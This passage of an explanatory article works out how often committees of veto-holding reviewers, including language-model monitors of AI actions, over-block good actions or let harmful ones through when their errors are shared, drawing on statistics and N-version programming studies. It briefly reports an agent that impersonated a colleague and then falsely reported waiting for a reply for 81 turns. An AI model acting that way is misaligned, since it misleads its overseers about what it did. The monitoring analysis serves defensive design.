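# How often a committee of veto-holders blocks an action when its members' errors are independent or shared

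## What a veto committee is and the two errors it can make

A veto committee is a group in which any one member can block a proposed action by objecting. A clinic applies this rule when it discharges a patient only if several tests all come back negative. An AI developer applies it when several language models check each step before an automated system takes it, and one objection cancels the step. A veto committee also needs a default for when a member objects, which is usually to do nothing.

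Each member accepts some actions and objects to the rest, and the committee permits only the actions that every member accepts. If member i accepts the set A_i, a committee of n members permits A_1 ∩ A_2 ∩ … ∩ A_n. Adding a member can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Each added member therefore gives the committee another chance to stop harmful actions, but also good ones.

### The unanimous committee in the theory of agents

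Theorists usually describe a rational agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome; the agent picks the outcome with the highest number. This works only if the agent can rank any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. Some agents have incomplete preferences, meaning that for certain pairs they keep whichever outcome they already have. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, argued that if nobody can exploit such an agent through a series of trades, it behaves like a committee of utility maximizers who must all agree to any change. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay he later wrote with David Lorell, gives an example in which John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

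| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a different pizza, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. If they hold mushroom, John would accept pepperoni or sausage and David would accept either of those or anchovy, so they can swap only for pepperoni or sausage. If they hold anchovy, David would accept only sausage, so that is the only swap they can make. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni because David objects, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No single utility function reproduces this behavior. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but the pair prefers pepperoni.

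Wentworth no longer thinks the committee is a stable description of such an agent. John could promise to let some mushroom-to-anchovy swaps pass if David lets some anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps pass. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which they both prefer. So members who can bargain have a reason to agree to give up their vetoes until the group acts like one utility maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof, and it assumes, among other things, that the members expect the same offers. The argument also has little force for a committee whose members vote separately and cannot make deals, as when a developer collects verdicts from several models and counts the objections.

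In *The Geometric Expectation*, Scott Garrabrant recommends a way of averaging that acts as a softer kind of veto. Each nonnegative value is raised to the power of its weight, and the results are multiplied. With equal weights this is the geometric mean. Applied to the members of a group, it gives zero whenever any member with positive weight gets zero. For example, an option worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0 to three equally weighted members has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric average of 0, so it loses to an option worth 0.3 to each. This veto depends on where zero is set. Adding 0.1 to every value gives the uneven option about 0.46 and the even one 0.4, which reverses the choice. A veto committee does not depend on such a scale, because each member either objects or does not.

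### False vetoes and misses

In the pizza example, John objects to anchovy because he dislikes it, and nobody makes a mistake. A committee can make errors only if there is a standard from outside the committee for which actions are acceptable and which are harmful. Given such a standard, a member can make two kinds of error.

A false veto is a member's objection to an acceptable action, and a is the fraction of acceptable actions that a member vetoes. A miss is a member's failure to object to a harmful action, and m is the fraction of harmful actions that a member misses. The over-blocking rate B_n is the chance that at least one of n members vetoes an acceptable action. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate when the members are statistical tests. The pass-through rate M_n is the chance that none of the n members vetoes a harmful action. For a committee of one, B_1 = a and M_1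 = m. Adding members never lowers B_n or raises M_n.

A member may object to an acceptable action because of an honest error or because of different values, and the rate a counts both. Suppose reviewers check outgoing messages for leaked medical records. One reviewer objects because she mistakes an invoice number for a patient number, and she withdraws once someone points this out. Another objects to every message about fertility treatment because he thinks the treatment is wrong. He has read the messages correctly, and better information will not change his mind. Training that makes reviewers more accurate reduces honest errors but not his objections. If the committee exists to protect several sets of values, its designers may even have wanted his veto, and he is then disputing the outside standard that labels the message acceptable.

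B_n also treats all acceptable actions alike. It measures the share that the committee blocks, but it is a poor guide to how useful the remaining ones are. Once John and David hold a sausage pizza, they turn down every offer and lose nothing, because each already has his favorite. A different committee might let through 99% of acceptable actions and block the one that would have finished the job. A low M_n is not an achievement by itself either, since a committee that objects to everything has a pass-through rate of zero.

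### Agreement is not the same as shared error

Two members have correlated errors if they tend to go wrong on the same actions. The error correlation, rho (ρ), is 0 when one member's error gives no information about the other's and 1 when they err on exactly the same actions. Estimating ρ from how often members vote alike gives the wrong answer when the members are competent, because they often agree by both being right.

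Two members who each object to 10% of acceptable proposals and miss 20% of harmful ones will vote alike 75% of the time if their errors are independent and half of all proposals are harmful. The correlation between their votes over all proposals is about 0.49, which comes entirely from the mixture of acceptable and harmful proposals. Within each group, the correlation is zero.

Medical statisticians have long faced this problem with diagnostic tests, and they handle it by sorting the cases first. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* treats healthy and diseased animals separately. In each group, it compares how often two tests are both right with how often they would both be right by chance, given their known accuracies, and counts only the excess as dependence. Researchers who compare language models make a similar correction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines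 AI Oversight* (2025) measures similarity beyond the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The second measure suits multiple-choice questions but does not work for vetoes, because a vote to object or stay silent has only one wrong answer, so two members who are both wrong always agree.

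Separating acceptable actions from harmful ones gives two correlations between members' errors, and these can differ. For example, two models might both veto anything that mentions explosives, including a chemistry lesson, but overlook different kinds of fraud. Their false vetoes would be strongly correlated, while their misses would be almost uncorrelated.

### Two members, with and without shared errors

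The simplest committee that shows the effect has two members with equal error rates. In this example, a is 10%, m is 20%, and the committee reviews 1,000 acceptable actions. If the members err independently, they both object to 10% of 10% of these actions, which is 10. In the right half of the table, the correlation between the members' errors on acceptable actions is 0.5, and each member still objects to 100 of them.

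| 1,000 acceptable actions | Independent: second objects | Independent: second silent | ρ = 0.5: second objects | ρ = 0.5: second silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First objects | 10 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
| First silent | 90 | 810 | 45 | 855 |

The committee permits only the actions that neither member vetoes. Independent members permit 810 and block 190, so B_2 is 19%. Correlated members permit 855 and block 145, so B_2 is 14.5%. Correlated members block fewer because they more often falsely veto the same actions, and a second veto of an action doesn't block anything more.

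Now put 1,000 harmful actions before the same two members. Each misses 200 of them.

| 1,000 harmful actions | Independent: second objects | Independent: second silent | ρ = 0.5: second objects | ρ = 0.5: second silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First objects | 640 | 160 | 720 | 80 |
| First silent | 160 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Here a failure is an action that neither member vetoes. There are 40 failures when errors are independent and 120 when they are correlated, so M_2 rises from 4% to 12%. Correlation lowers the over-blocking rate by about a quarter and triples the pass-through rate, even though neither member's accuracy has changed.

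Both results follow from formulas that epidemiologists use when either of two positive tests counts as a positive diagnosis; *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for paratuberculosis in sheep, sets them out with one covariance term for diseased animals and another for healthy ones. For two members with equal error rates they become

1 − B_2 = (1 − a)² + ρ·a(1 − a), with ρ measured on acceptable actions,

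M_2 = m² + ρ·m(1 − m), with ρ measured on harmful actions.

Correlation thus lowers the over-blocking rate by ρ·a(1 − a) and raises the pass-through rate by ρ·m(1 − m). If a and m are equal and the two correlations are equal, the shifts are the same size in percentage points, but the proportional change is much larger for M_2, which starts from the small number m², than for B_2, which starts from nearly 2a. The formulas also show why false vetoes and misses need separate correlations. In the example, members who share only their false vetoes do better than independent members, because B_2 falls to 14.5% while M_2 stays at 4%. If they share only their misses, both rates are at their worse values, with B_2 at 19% and M_2 at 12%.

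Real tests behave much like this. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined patients with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. If a positive result counts as an objection to sending the patient home, the repeated test is a two-member veto committee. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer and missed 1 of the 10 with it. If the second test erred independently at the same rates, the predicted B_2 would be 18.9% and the predicted M_2 would be 1.0%. If the two tests' errors had a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, the predictions would be 14.4% and 5.5%.

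After the second round of tests, 177 of the patients without cancer had at least one positive result, so the actual B_2 was 13.6%. The second test added 48 false alarms, well below the number independence predicts. It found no further cancer, because the one patient the first test missed tested negative again. Fanshawe and colleagues put the correlation at 0.479 among patients without cancer and 0.667 among those with it. The first figure is based on more than a thousand people but the second on only ten, and the 95% confidence interval for the pair's sensitivity allows an M_2 anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The same imbalance is likely wherever harmful cases are rare, so a committee's owner soon learns how much it over-blocks but may wait a long time to learn what it lets through.

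### The effect of adding members

One objection to building safe AI systems out of many parts, each with a veto, is that the system would never do anything. With enough members, even a small chance of a veto from each makes at least one veto almost certain. One reply is that members may grow more alike as their number increases, in which case they veto the same actions and the committee stays usable. In the extreme case, where all members err on exactly the same actions, B_n stays at a and M_n stays at m however large n becomes, so the committee blocks no more good actions than a single member would and stops no more harmful ones.

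Committees of similar AI models presumably lie between that extreme and full independence. The error rates and the way errors overlap across the whole group determine how much over-blocking these committees avoid, how much protection they give up, and whether the two amounts change at the same rate as n grows. In a committee of more than two members, the correlation between pairs is not enough to determine that overlap.

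## Estimating the odds of a veto when members err independently

Suppose every member of a veto committee vetoes a fraction a of acceptable actions, and the members' errors are independent. Each member then stays silent about an acceptable action with probability 1 − a, and all n stay silent with probability (1 − a)^n. In every other case the committee blocks the action, so

B_n = 1 − (1 − a)^n.

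A harmful action gets through only if every member misses it, which gives

M_n = m^n.

For two members with a at 10% and m at 20%, these formulas give the 19% and 4% of the earlier example.

The errors must be independent across the whole group, not just between pairs. Suppose two members each miss half of all harmful actions, independently, and a third misses exactly those on which the first two vote the same way. Any two of the three err independently, so the formula gives a one-in-eight chance that all three miss a harmful action. The actual chance is one in four, because the third misses whenever the first two both do.

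Engineers multiply probabilities in the same way for machines. A series system fails if any component fails, just as a veto committee blocks an acceptable action if any member errs. A parallel system fails only if all its components fail, just as the committee passes a harmful action only if every member errs. Engineering notes from Auburn University give the example of a parallel system with four components, each with a 5% chance of failing. The system fails with probability 0.05^4, or about 6 in a million.

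If members have different rates, each contributes its own factor:

B_n = 1 − (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)…(1 − a_n)

M_n = m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n

Suppose three members veto 1%, 5% and 20% of acceptable actions and miss 50%, 20% and 5% of harmful ones. The over-blocking rate B_3 is then 24.8%, and the pass-through rate M_3 is 0.5%. Using the members' average rates in the equal-rate formulas would give 23.8% and 1.6%. Averaging unequal rates always understates B_3 and overstates M_3, because replacing unequal probabilities with their average increases their product. Here it barely changes the over-blocking rate but roughly triples the pass-through rate.

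### The family-wise error rate

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that some effect does not exist, and gives a false alarm if it rejects that hypothesis when it is true. In a veto committee, the null hypothesis is that the action is acceptable, and a member rejects that hypothesis by objecting, so a false veto is a false alarm. *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Dependence* (Karabatsos, 2025) defines the family-wise error rate as the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests, and B_n fits that definition.

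The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, applies the formula to trials that measure several outcomes and count a benefit on any one of them as success. If the drug does nothing and each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a false benefit, the chance of at least one false benefit is about 5% for two independent outcomes, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Correlation can make the increase smaller. *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* (Bratton, Parmar and colleagues, 2016) puts the maximum chance of at least one false benefit at 4.5% when two treatments share a control group.

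In such a trial, a false alarm lets a useless drug through, whereas in a veto committee it stops a good action. The tests in a trial also concern different outcomes, so some null hypotheses may be true and others false, but committee members all judge the same action, which is either acceptable or not. Some genetic studies are closer to the committee case. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes how researchers can test many variants within one gene and link the gene to a trait if any single variant passes its test.

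### How the two rates change as members join

The nth member blocks an additional acceptable action only if it objects and the first n − 1 members do not, which happens with probability a(1 − a)^(n−1). If a is 5%, the second member adds 4.75 percentage points to the over-blocking rate B_n, the tenth adds 3.2 and the fiftieth adds 0.4. B_n rises almost in proportion to n at first, because members rarely veto the same acceptable action. It flattens as it approaches 100%, because later members increasingly object to actions that someone else has already blocked.

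| Members | n × a, with a = 5% | B_n, with a = 5% | M_n, with m = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 9.75% | 1 in 25 |
| 5 | 25% | 22.6% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 50% | 40.1% | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 14 | 70% | 51.2% | 1 in 6.1 billion |
| 20 | 100% | 64.2% | 1 in 95 trillion |

The committee blocks half of all acceptable actions when (1 − a)^n = 1/2, which means n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − a). For small a, −ln(1 − a) is only slightly larger than a, so the halfway point is near (ln 2)/a, or about 0.69/a. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the inequality behind this approximation, (1 − a)^n ≤ e^(−an), for chains of reasoning steps. Because of this inequality, the true halfway point always comes slightly earlier than the approximation. With a at 5%, the exact answer is 13.5 and the approximation gives 13.9, so B_n passes 50% at the fourteenth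 member either way. With a at 1%, B_n passes 50% at the 69th member.

Each new member multiplies M_n by m, so M_n falls much faster than B_n rises. With m at 20%, M_n is 0.032% at five members and about one in ten million at ten. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first few members, while later members still block many acceptable actions. The fifth member blocks another 41 of every 1,000 acceptable actions but stops only about 1.3 more of every 1,000 harmful ones. The tenth blocks another 32 of every 1,000 acceptable actions and stops fewer than one additional harmful action in two million.

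The very small values of M_n come from multiplication and are hard to check by observation. To show with 95% confidence that M_10 is no higher than one in ten million, a developer would need to test the committee on about 30 million harmful actions and see it block every one, so in practice anyone who quotes such a figure is relying on the assumption that members err independently.

### How often each member may object

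A designer may start with a limit on the over-blocking rate, B*, and work back to the false-veto rate that each member can have. Setting 1 − (1 − a)^n equal to B* and solving for a gives the Šidák allowance:

a = 1 − (1 − B*)^(1/n)

The Bonferroni allowance is simpler:

a = B*/n

With ten members and a limit of 5%, Šidák allows each member a false-veto rate of 0.512% and Bonferroni allows 0.5%.

The Bonferroni allowance works however the members' errors overlap. If we add up the fractions of acceptable actions that each member vetoes, an action that three members veto counts three times, although the committee blocks it only once. The sum therefore can't be smaller than B_n, so B_n is at most n × a. If n × a equals the limit, the committee stays within it.

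Bonferroni's guarantee holds however members' errors are related, and the gene-testing paper calls it a popular misconception that the method assumes anything about dependence. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of online notes, instead describes Bonferroni as assuming that two false alarms never occur together. The guarantee doesn't need that assumption, but B_n reaches n × a only when it is true. If members veto some of the same acceptable actions, the allowance is stricter than it needs to be.

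If members' errors are independent, Šidák's allowance puts the share of acceptable actions blocked exactly at the chosen limit. As Karabatsos explains, the allowance is stricter than necessary if the errors are positively dependent and too lenient if they are negatively dependent. The possible excess is tiny when the limit is low. With a limit of 5%, each of ten members is allowed a rate of 0.512%, and together they would block 5.12% of acceptable actions if no two ever vetoed the same one. With a limit of 50%, each is allowed 6.7%, and without any overlap they would block 67%.

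The two allowances are nearly equal at low limits because independent rare errors seldom coincide. Karabatsos applied both corrections at the 5% level to 28,679 tests on survey data about American secondary-school students. Šidák's left 23,901 results significant and Bonferroni's left 23,895. A designer with a low limit therefore loses almost nothing by using Bonferroni, and would need evidence that false vetoes overlap to justify a much more generous allowance.

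Members need not receive equal shares of the committee's false-veto limit. The FDA gives an example in which four tests have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the same weights and a limit of 5%, four committee members could have false-veto rates of 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%. If their errors are independent, the rates need only satisfy (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)(1 − a_3)(1 − a_4) = 0.95, so the fourth member could have a rate of 0.59% if the other three rates stayed the same. A designer might give the largest share to a member whose false vetoes are hardest to reduce. Stricter allowances also tend to make members miss more harmful actions. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason and Robertson, 2020) describes the corresponding problem in statistical testing, where stricter corrections make tests miss more real effects.

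### Plans with many steps

An AI system often carries out a plan of many steps, and a developer may require the committee to clear each one. If the plan has T acceptable steps and n members review them all, it needs nT separate silences. The chance that at least one member blocks it somewhere is

1 − (1 − a)^(nT).

This formula requires errors to be independent between steps as well as between members, so one member's false veto of step 3 must not make that member more likely to veto step 4. It also treats the whole plan as blocked after one veto, with no chance to revise the step and try again.

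If five members each wrongly veto an acceptable action 1% of the time (a = 1%), they block 4.9% of acceptable single actions but 63.4% of acceptable 20-step plans. They block about half of acceptable plans at 14 steps, because such a plan passes only if all 70 individual decisions are free of a veto. Halving a to 0.5% roughly doubles that length, to 28 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly finds that when an AI model's step accuracy is already high, a small improvement greatly extends the length of task it can finish. To keep the over-blocking rate for a 20-step plan below 5%, the Bonferroni rule would limit each of the five members to a wrongful veto rate of 0.05% per step. That guarantee holds even if errors are correlated between steps.

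Researchers disagree about whether failures multiply this way. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. He later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results pooled from many tasks cannot show this. Even if the failure rate is constant within every task, it will appear to fall across a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because the runs that last longest without failure are mostly on easy ones.

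*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the multiplication directly. It gave 19 models software jobs made up of linked subtasks and measured their success on the separate subtasks and on whole chains. On the 20-subtask chains that at least one model passed, the models succeeded 74% of the time, 33 percentage points above the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks. Grading may explain part of this gap, because a chain's grade depends only on the final result and the earlier subtasks that later ones need.

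These studies measure task success, not vetoes, but a committee's errors could easily cluster in a similar way. A member who objects to any mention of explosives will veto most steps of a plan for one chemistry lesson and no steps of a plan for another. At the extreme, each member vetoes either every step of an acceptable plan or none of them. The five members above would then block only 4.9% of acceptable 20-step plans, the same rate as for single actions.

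If a plan contains k harmful steps and needs all of them to succeed, its chance of getting past the committee under independence is M_n^k. This assumes that members could recognize the harm in individual steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They attribute the damage to how the steps connected. A reviewer who saw only one of the waiting reports would have had little reason to object.

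### Fixed rates, equal difficulty and separate votes

Even for single actions, the formulas hold only if a and m are the same for every action of the relevant kind. Suppose instead that each member vetoes 1% of the easy acceptable actions and 9% of the hard ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. The average is still 5%, but ten members who vote separately block 9.6% of the easy actions and 61.1% of the hard ones. Overall they block 35.3%, which is less than the 40.1% the formula gives.

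The effect on misses is larger. If each member misses 5% of obvious harmful actions and 35% of subtle ones, the average is 20% when both kinds are equally common. Five members then let through 0.26% of harmful actions, about eight times the 0.032% predicted from the average alone. The members err together because they find the same actions hard, even though none of them copies another's vote. PTC's *Product Rule*, an entry in a reliability manual, gives the mechanical example of two equally strong parts carrying the same load, where a load that breaks one will probably break the other.

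Error rates that change over time can have the same effect. If every reviewer is careful in the morning and tired by evening, actions reviewed in the evening are like the hard ones in this example.

Members must also not influence each other's votes. A later member's vote matters only when no one before her has vetoed the action, and their silence may reassure her. Suppose two members each miss 20% of harmful actions when working alone. If the second member misses 50% of the harmful actions she knows the first has let pass, M_2, the share that both miss, is 10% instead of 4%.

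## Recalculating the odds when members share errors

When members share errors, a, m and n no longer determine B_n and M_n, but they still limit them. A committee blocks everything that its most objecting member vetoes, so B_n is at least as large as the largest individual false-veto rate. By the Bonferroni argument, it is no larger than the sum of the rates:

max(a_1, …, a_n) ≤ B_n ≤ a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n

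A harmful action passes only if every member misses it, so M_n is at most the smallest individual miss rate. M_n can be zero if the members' catch rates, 1 − m_i, add up to at least 100%, because the actions they catch could then cover all the harmful ones. For example, two members who each catch 80% of harmful actions could together catch all of them.

For ten members with a at 5% and m at 20%, B_10 can range from 5% to 50%, and M_10 from zero to 20%. If their errors are independent, B_10 is 40.1% and M_10 is about one in ten million. The individual rates alone don't determine where in these ranges a committee falls.

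### Positive correlation between pairs is not enough

Both rates depend on how often all the members stay silent together, which is 1 − B_n for acceptable actions and M_n for harmful ones. If joint silence is at least as common as the independent formula predicts, which statisticians call positive orthant dependence, the formula gives an upper limit on B_n and a lower limit on M_n.

This condition holds if no member becomes less likely to stay silent about a given kind of action when everyone before her has stayed silent. The chance that all the members stay silent is then at least the product of their usual chances of staying silent about such actions. The reviewer in the earlier example fits this pattern, because she misses more harmful actions when she knows a colleague has let them pass.

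With two members, the condition means that their errors have a correlation of zero or more. With three or more, the committee can block more than independence predicts even when every pair of members has positively correlated errors. Suppose one reviewer checks messages for privacy, another for copyright and another for security. Each vetoes 100 of 1,000 acceptable messages. All three veto the same 12 garbled messages, and each vetoes another 88 that nobody else objects to. Any two reviewers share 12 vetoes, slightly more than the 10 that independence predicts, so each pair has a correlation of 0.02. The committee blocks 12 + 3 × 88 = 276 messages, more than the 271 that independence predicts.

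This is because all the overlap falls on a few messages. When three members veto the same message, they create three overlapping pairs but block only two fewer messages than if they had vetoed three different ones. Specialists whose vetoes never overlapped would block 300 messages.

Specialists can also protect better than independence predicts. Suppose each of the three misses 200 of 1,000 harmful messages, and each pair misses 44 of the same ones, but the remaining member always catches those 44. The pairs again have a small positive correlation, since independence predicts 40 shared misses. Yet M_3 is zero, compared with 0.8% for independent members. A designer who wants to guarantee that M_3 won't exceed the independent figure therefore needs information about the whole group, because pairwise measurements narrow the range of possible values but usually don't determine M_3 exactly.

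### Members who find the same actions hard

The condition always holds in one common situation, which engineers studied in N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

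They imagined a large population of programs that programmers might write, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. For a veto committee, θ(x) is the fraction of possible members who would err on action x, so it measures how difficult the action is. If a developer picks two members separately at random, the chance that both miss a harmful action x is θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful actions gives

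M_2 = E[θ²] = m² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty, a measure of how much it differs between actions. M_2 equals the independent figure m² only if every harmful action is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. In one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and in another it has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins are independent within each condition, but a tail on one makes the 60% condition more likely, which makes a tail on the other more likely too.

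For a committee of any size, the formulas are

M_n = E[θ^n], averaged over harmful actions,

B_n = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^n], averaged over acceptable actions.

The average of a power is never smaller than the same power of the average. So if members are drawn separately from one population, M_n is at least m^n and B_n is at most 1 − (1 − a)^n. The correlation between two members' errors is Var(θ) divided by m(1 − m) for harmful actions, or by a(1 − a) for acceptable ones. In the earlier example of obvious and subtle harmful actions, a correlation of only 0.14 produced the eightfold rise in M_5.

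A much smaller correlation can matter more if errors are rare. For two members, shared errors multiply the independent pass-through rate by 1 + ρ(1 − m)/m, which is very large when m is tiny. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population of programs in which no program fails on 98.98% of inputs and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. On average, a program fails on about 0.02% of inputs. The error correlation between two of these programs is only 0.03, but both would fail on six inputs in a million, about 145 times the independent prediction. For majority votes, Eckhardt and Lee found that getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs instead of the 5 that independence suggests.

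These results describe the average committee from a population, and a particular committee may do better. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that fails on an input fails on it every time, so the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. Likewise, each member of a particular committee misses a fixed set of harmful actions, and M_n is the chance that an action is in all of these sets. Two members' sets may not overlap at all. Eckhardt and Lee accept this, but they note that such a pair is no better evidence about the population than two heads in two tosses are about whether a coin is fair.

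Developers can also choose members from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write with different methods. If one method has difficulty θ_A and another θ_B, the chance that a member from each misses the same harmful action is

M_2 = m_A × m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if both methods find the same actions hard and negative if each is good where the other is bad. Suppose fraud and malware are equally common. Members trained by one method miss 5% of fraud and 35% of malware, and members trained by the other miss 35% of fraud and 5% of malware. Two members trained by the same method both miss 6.25% of harmful actions. Two members trained by different methods both miss 1.75%, which is less than the 4% expected if their errors were independent.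 Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that redundant hardware can also do better than independence.

Mixing methods with opposite weaknesses can block more acceptable actions, but the increase can be small. Suppose each method's members veto 1% of one kind of acceptable action and 9% of another. Two members from the same method together block 9.6% of acceptable actions. If the methods have opposite weaknesses, one member from each together block 9.9%. In this example, mixing the methods blocks 4.5 percentage points more of the harmful actions and 0.3 points more of the acceptable ones. The example does not show how far real training methods have opposite weaknesses, and members trained by different methods may have difficulty with the same actions.

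### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers were already relying on the assumption of independence in real systems. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed, which comes close to giving each program a veto over a green light.

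Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same written specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each student got a different set of cases so that the entry test would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 results for a case differed from those of a separate, heavily tested program.

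The 27 programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would be only 127 such cases if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

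The published counts also let us calculate how often small committees would fail if they failed only when every member did. The table averages over all possible pairs and groups of three.

| Programs in the committee | Cases per million on which all fail | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Adding programs still helps a great deal, since a pair fails together about 1/54 as often as one program fails alone. But the formula that assumes independent errors is wrong by a factor of 36 for pairs and about 7,000 for groups of three.

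The effect of shared errors looks much smaller in the opposite calculation, which counts the cases where at least one of the 27 programs failed. There were 16,461 such cases, while about 18,835 would be expected if the programs failed independently. If each failure were a false veto, shared errors would have reduced over-blocking by about an eighth.

Four programs made the same kind of mistake but rarely failed on the same cases because of it. They compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. By contrast, two programs that tested whether three points lie on a line both overlooked one arrangement of the points. One failed 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first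 failed every time the second did. So finding that two members reason in the same faulty way is not enough to determine how many errors they share.

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. The programs that failed together often came from different universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson thought it unlikely that the shared specification had misled several students in the same way, because an earlier project had already found and removed problems in it. They also cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program and might not apply to others.

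In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They had 23 language models each write the program in three programming languages from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million cases. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 predicted if their errors were independent. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

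Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same question, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Adding members to a committee would not help if all their programs failed identically, but including any one of the 27 flawless programs would have caught every error. Groups of programs written in a single language had at least 17 times as many shared failures as independence predicted, a larger discrepancy than in the pooled result.

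The pattern also appears on other problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. They analyzed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, because mixing easy and hard tests would by itself make failures coincide. Majority votes among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model. These percentages would differ for a committee that acts only when no member vetoes, but they give some evidence that members from different models share fewer errors.

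### Three models with the same correlation

To estimate B_n and M_n for a larger committee from a correlation between pairs, a developer has to assume how errors overlap among three or more members. Three convenient assumptions give quite different answers. In the examples below, a is 5%, m is 20%, and ρ is 0.2 on both acceptable and harmful actions.

**The beta-binomial model.** This model assumes that difficulty θ varies smoothly between 0 and 1 according to a beta distribution, a family of curves that can take many shapes. It has a simple rule for working out how each silence changes the next member's chance of silence. If k members have already missed a harmful action, the next member misses it with probability

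[m(1 − ρ)/ρ + k] / [(1 − ρ)/ρ + k],

which here is (0.8 + k)/(4 + k). The first member therefore misses 20% of harmful actions. The second misses 36% of those that got past the first, the third 47% of those that got past both, the fourth 54% and the fifth 60%. Multiplying these five rates gives an M_5 of 1.1%. By the tenth member the rate is 75%, because the actions that remain are mostly very hard to recognize, and M_10 is 0.19%.

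The same process reduces over-blocking of acceptable actions. After k members have stayed silent, the next member vetoes with probability 0.2/(4 + k), which is 5% for the first member, 4% for the second and 1.5% for the tenth. Every member stays silent on about 83.5% of acceptable actions in a committee of five and about 76.1% in a committee of ten, so B_5 is 16.5% and B_10 is 23.9%.

**The one-factor Gaussian model.** Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use this model to describe groups of language models. Each member has a hidden score for each action and makes an error if the score falls below a threshold. The score is

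Z = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ.

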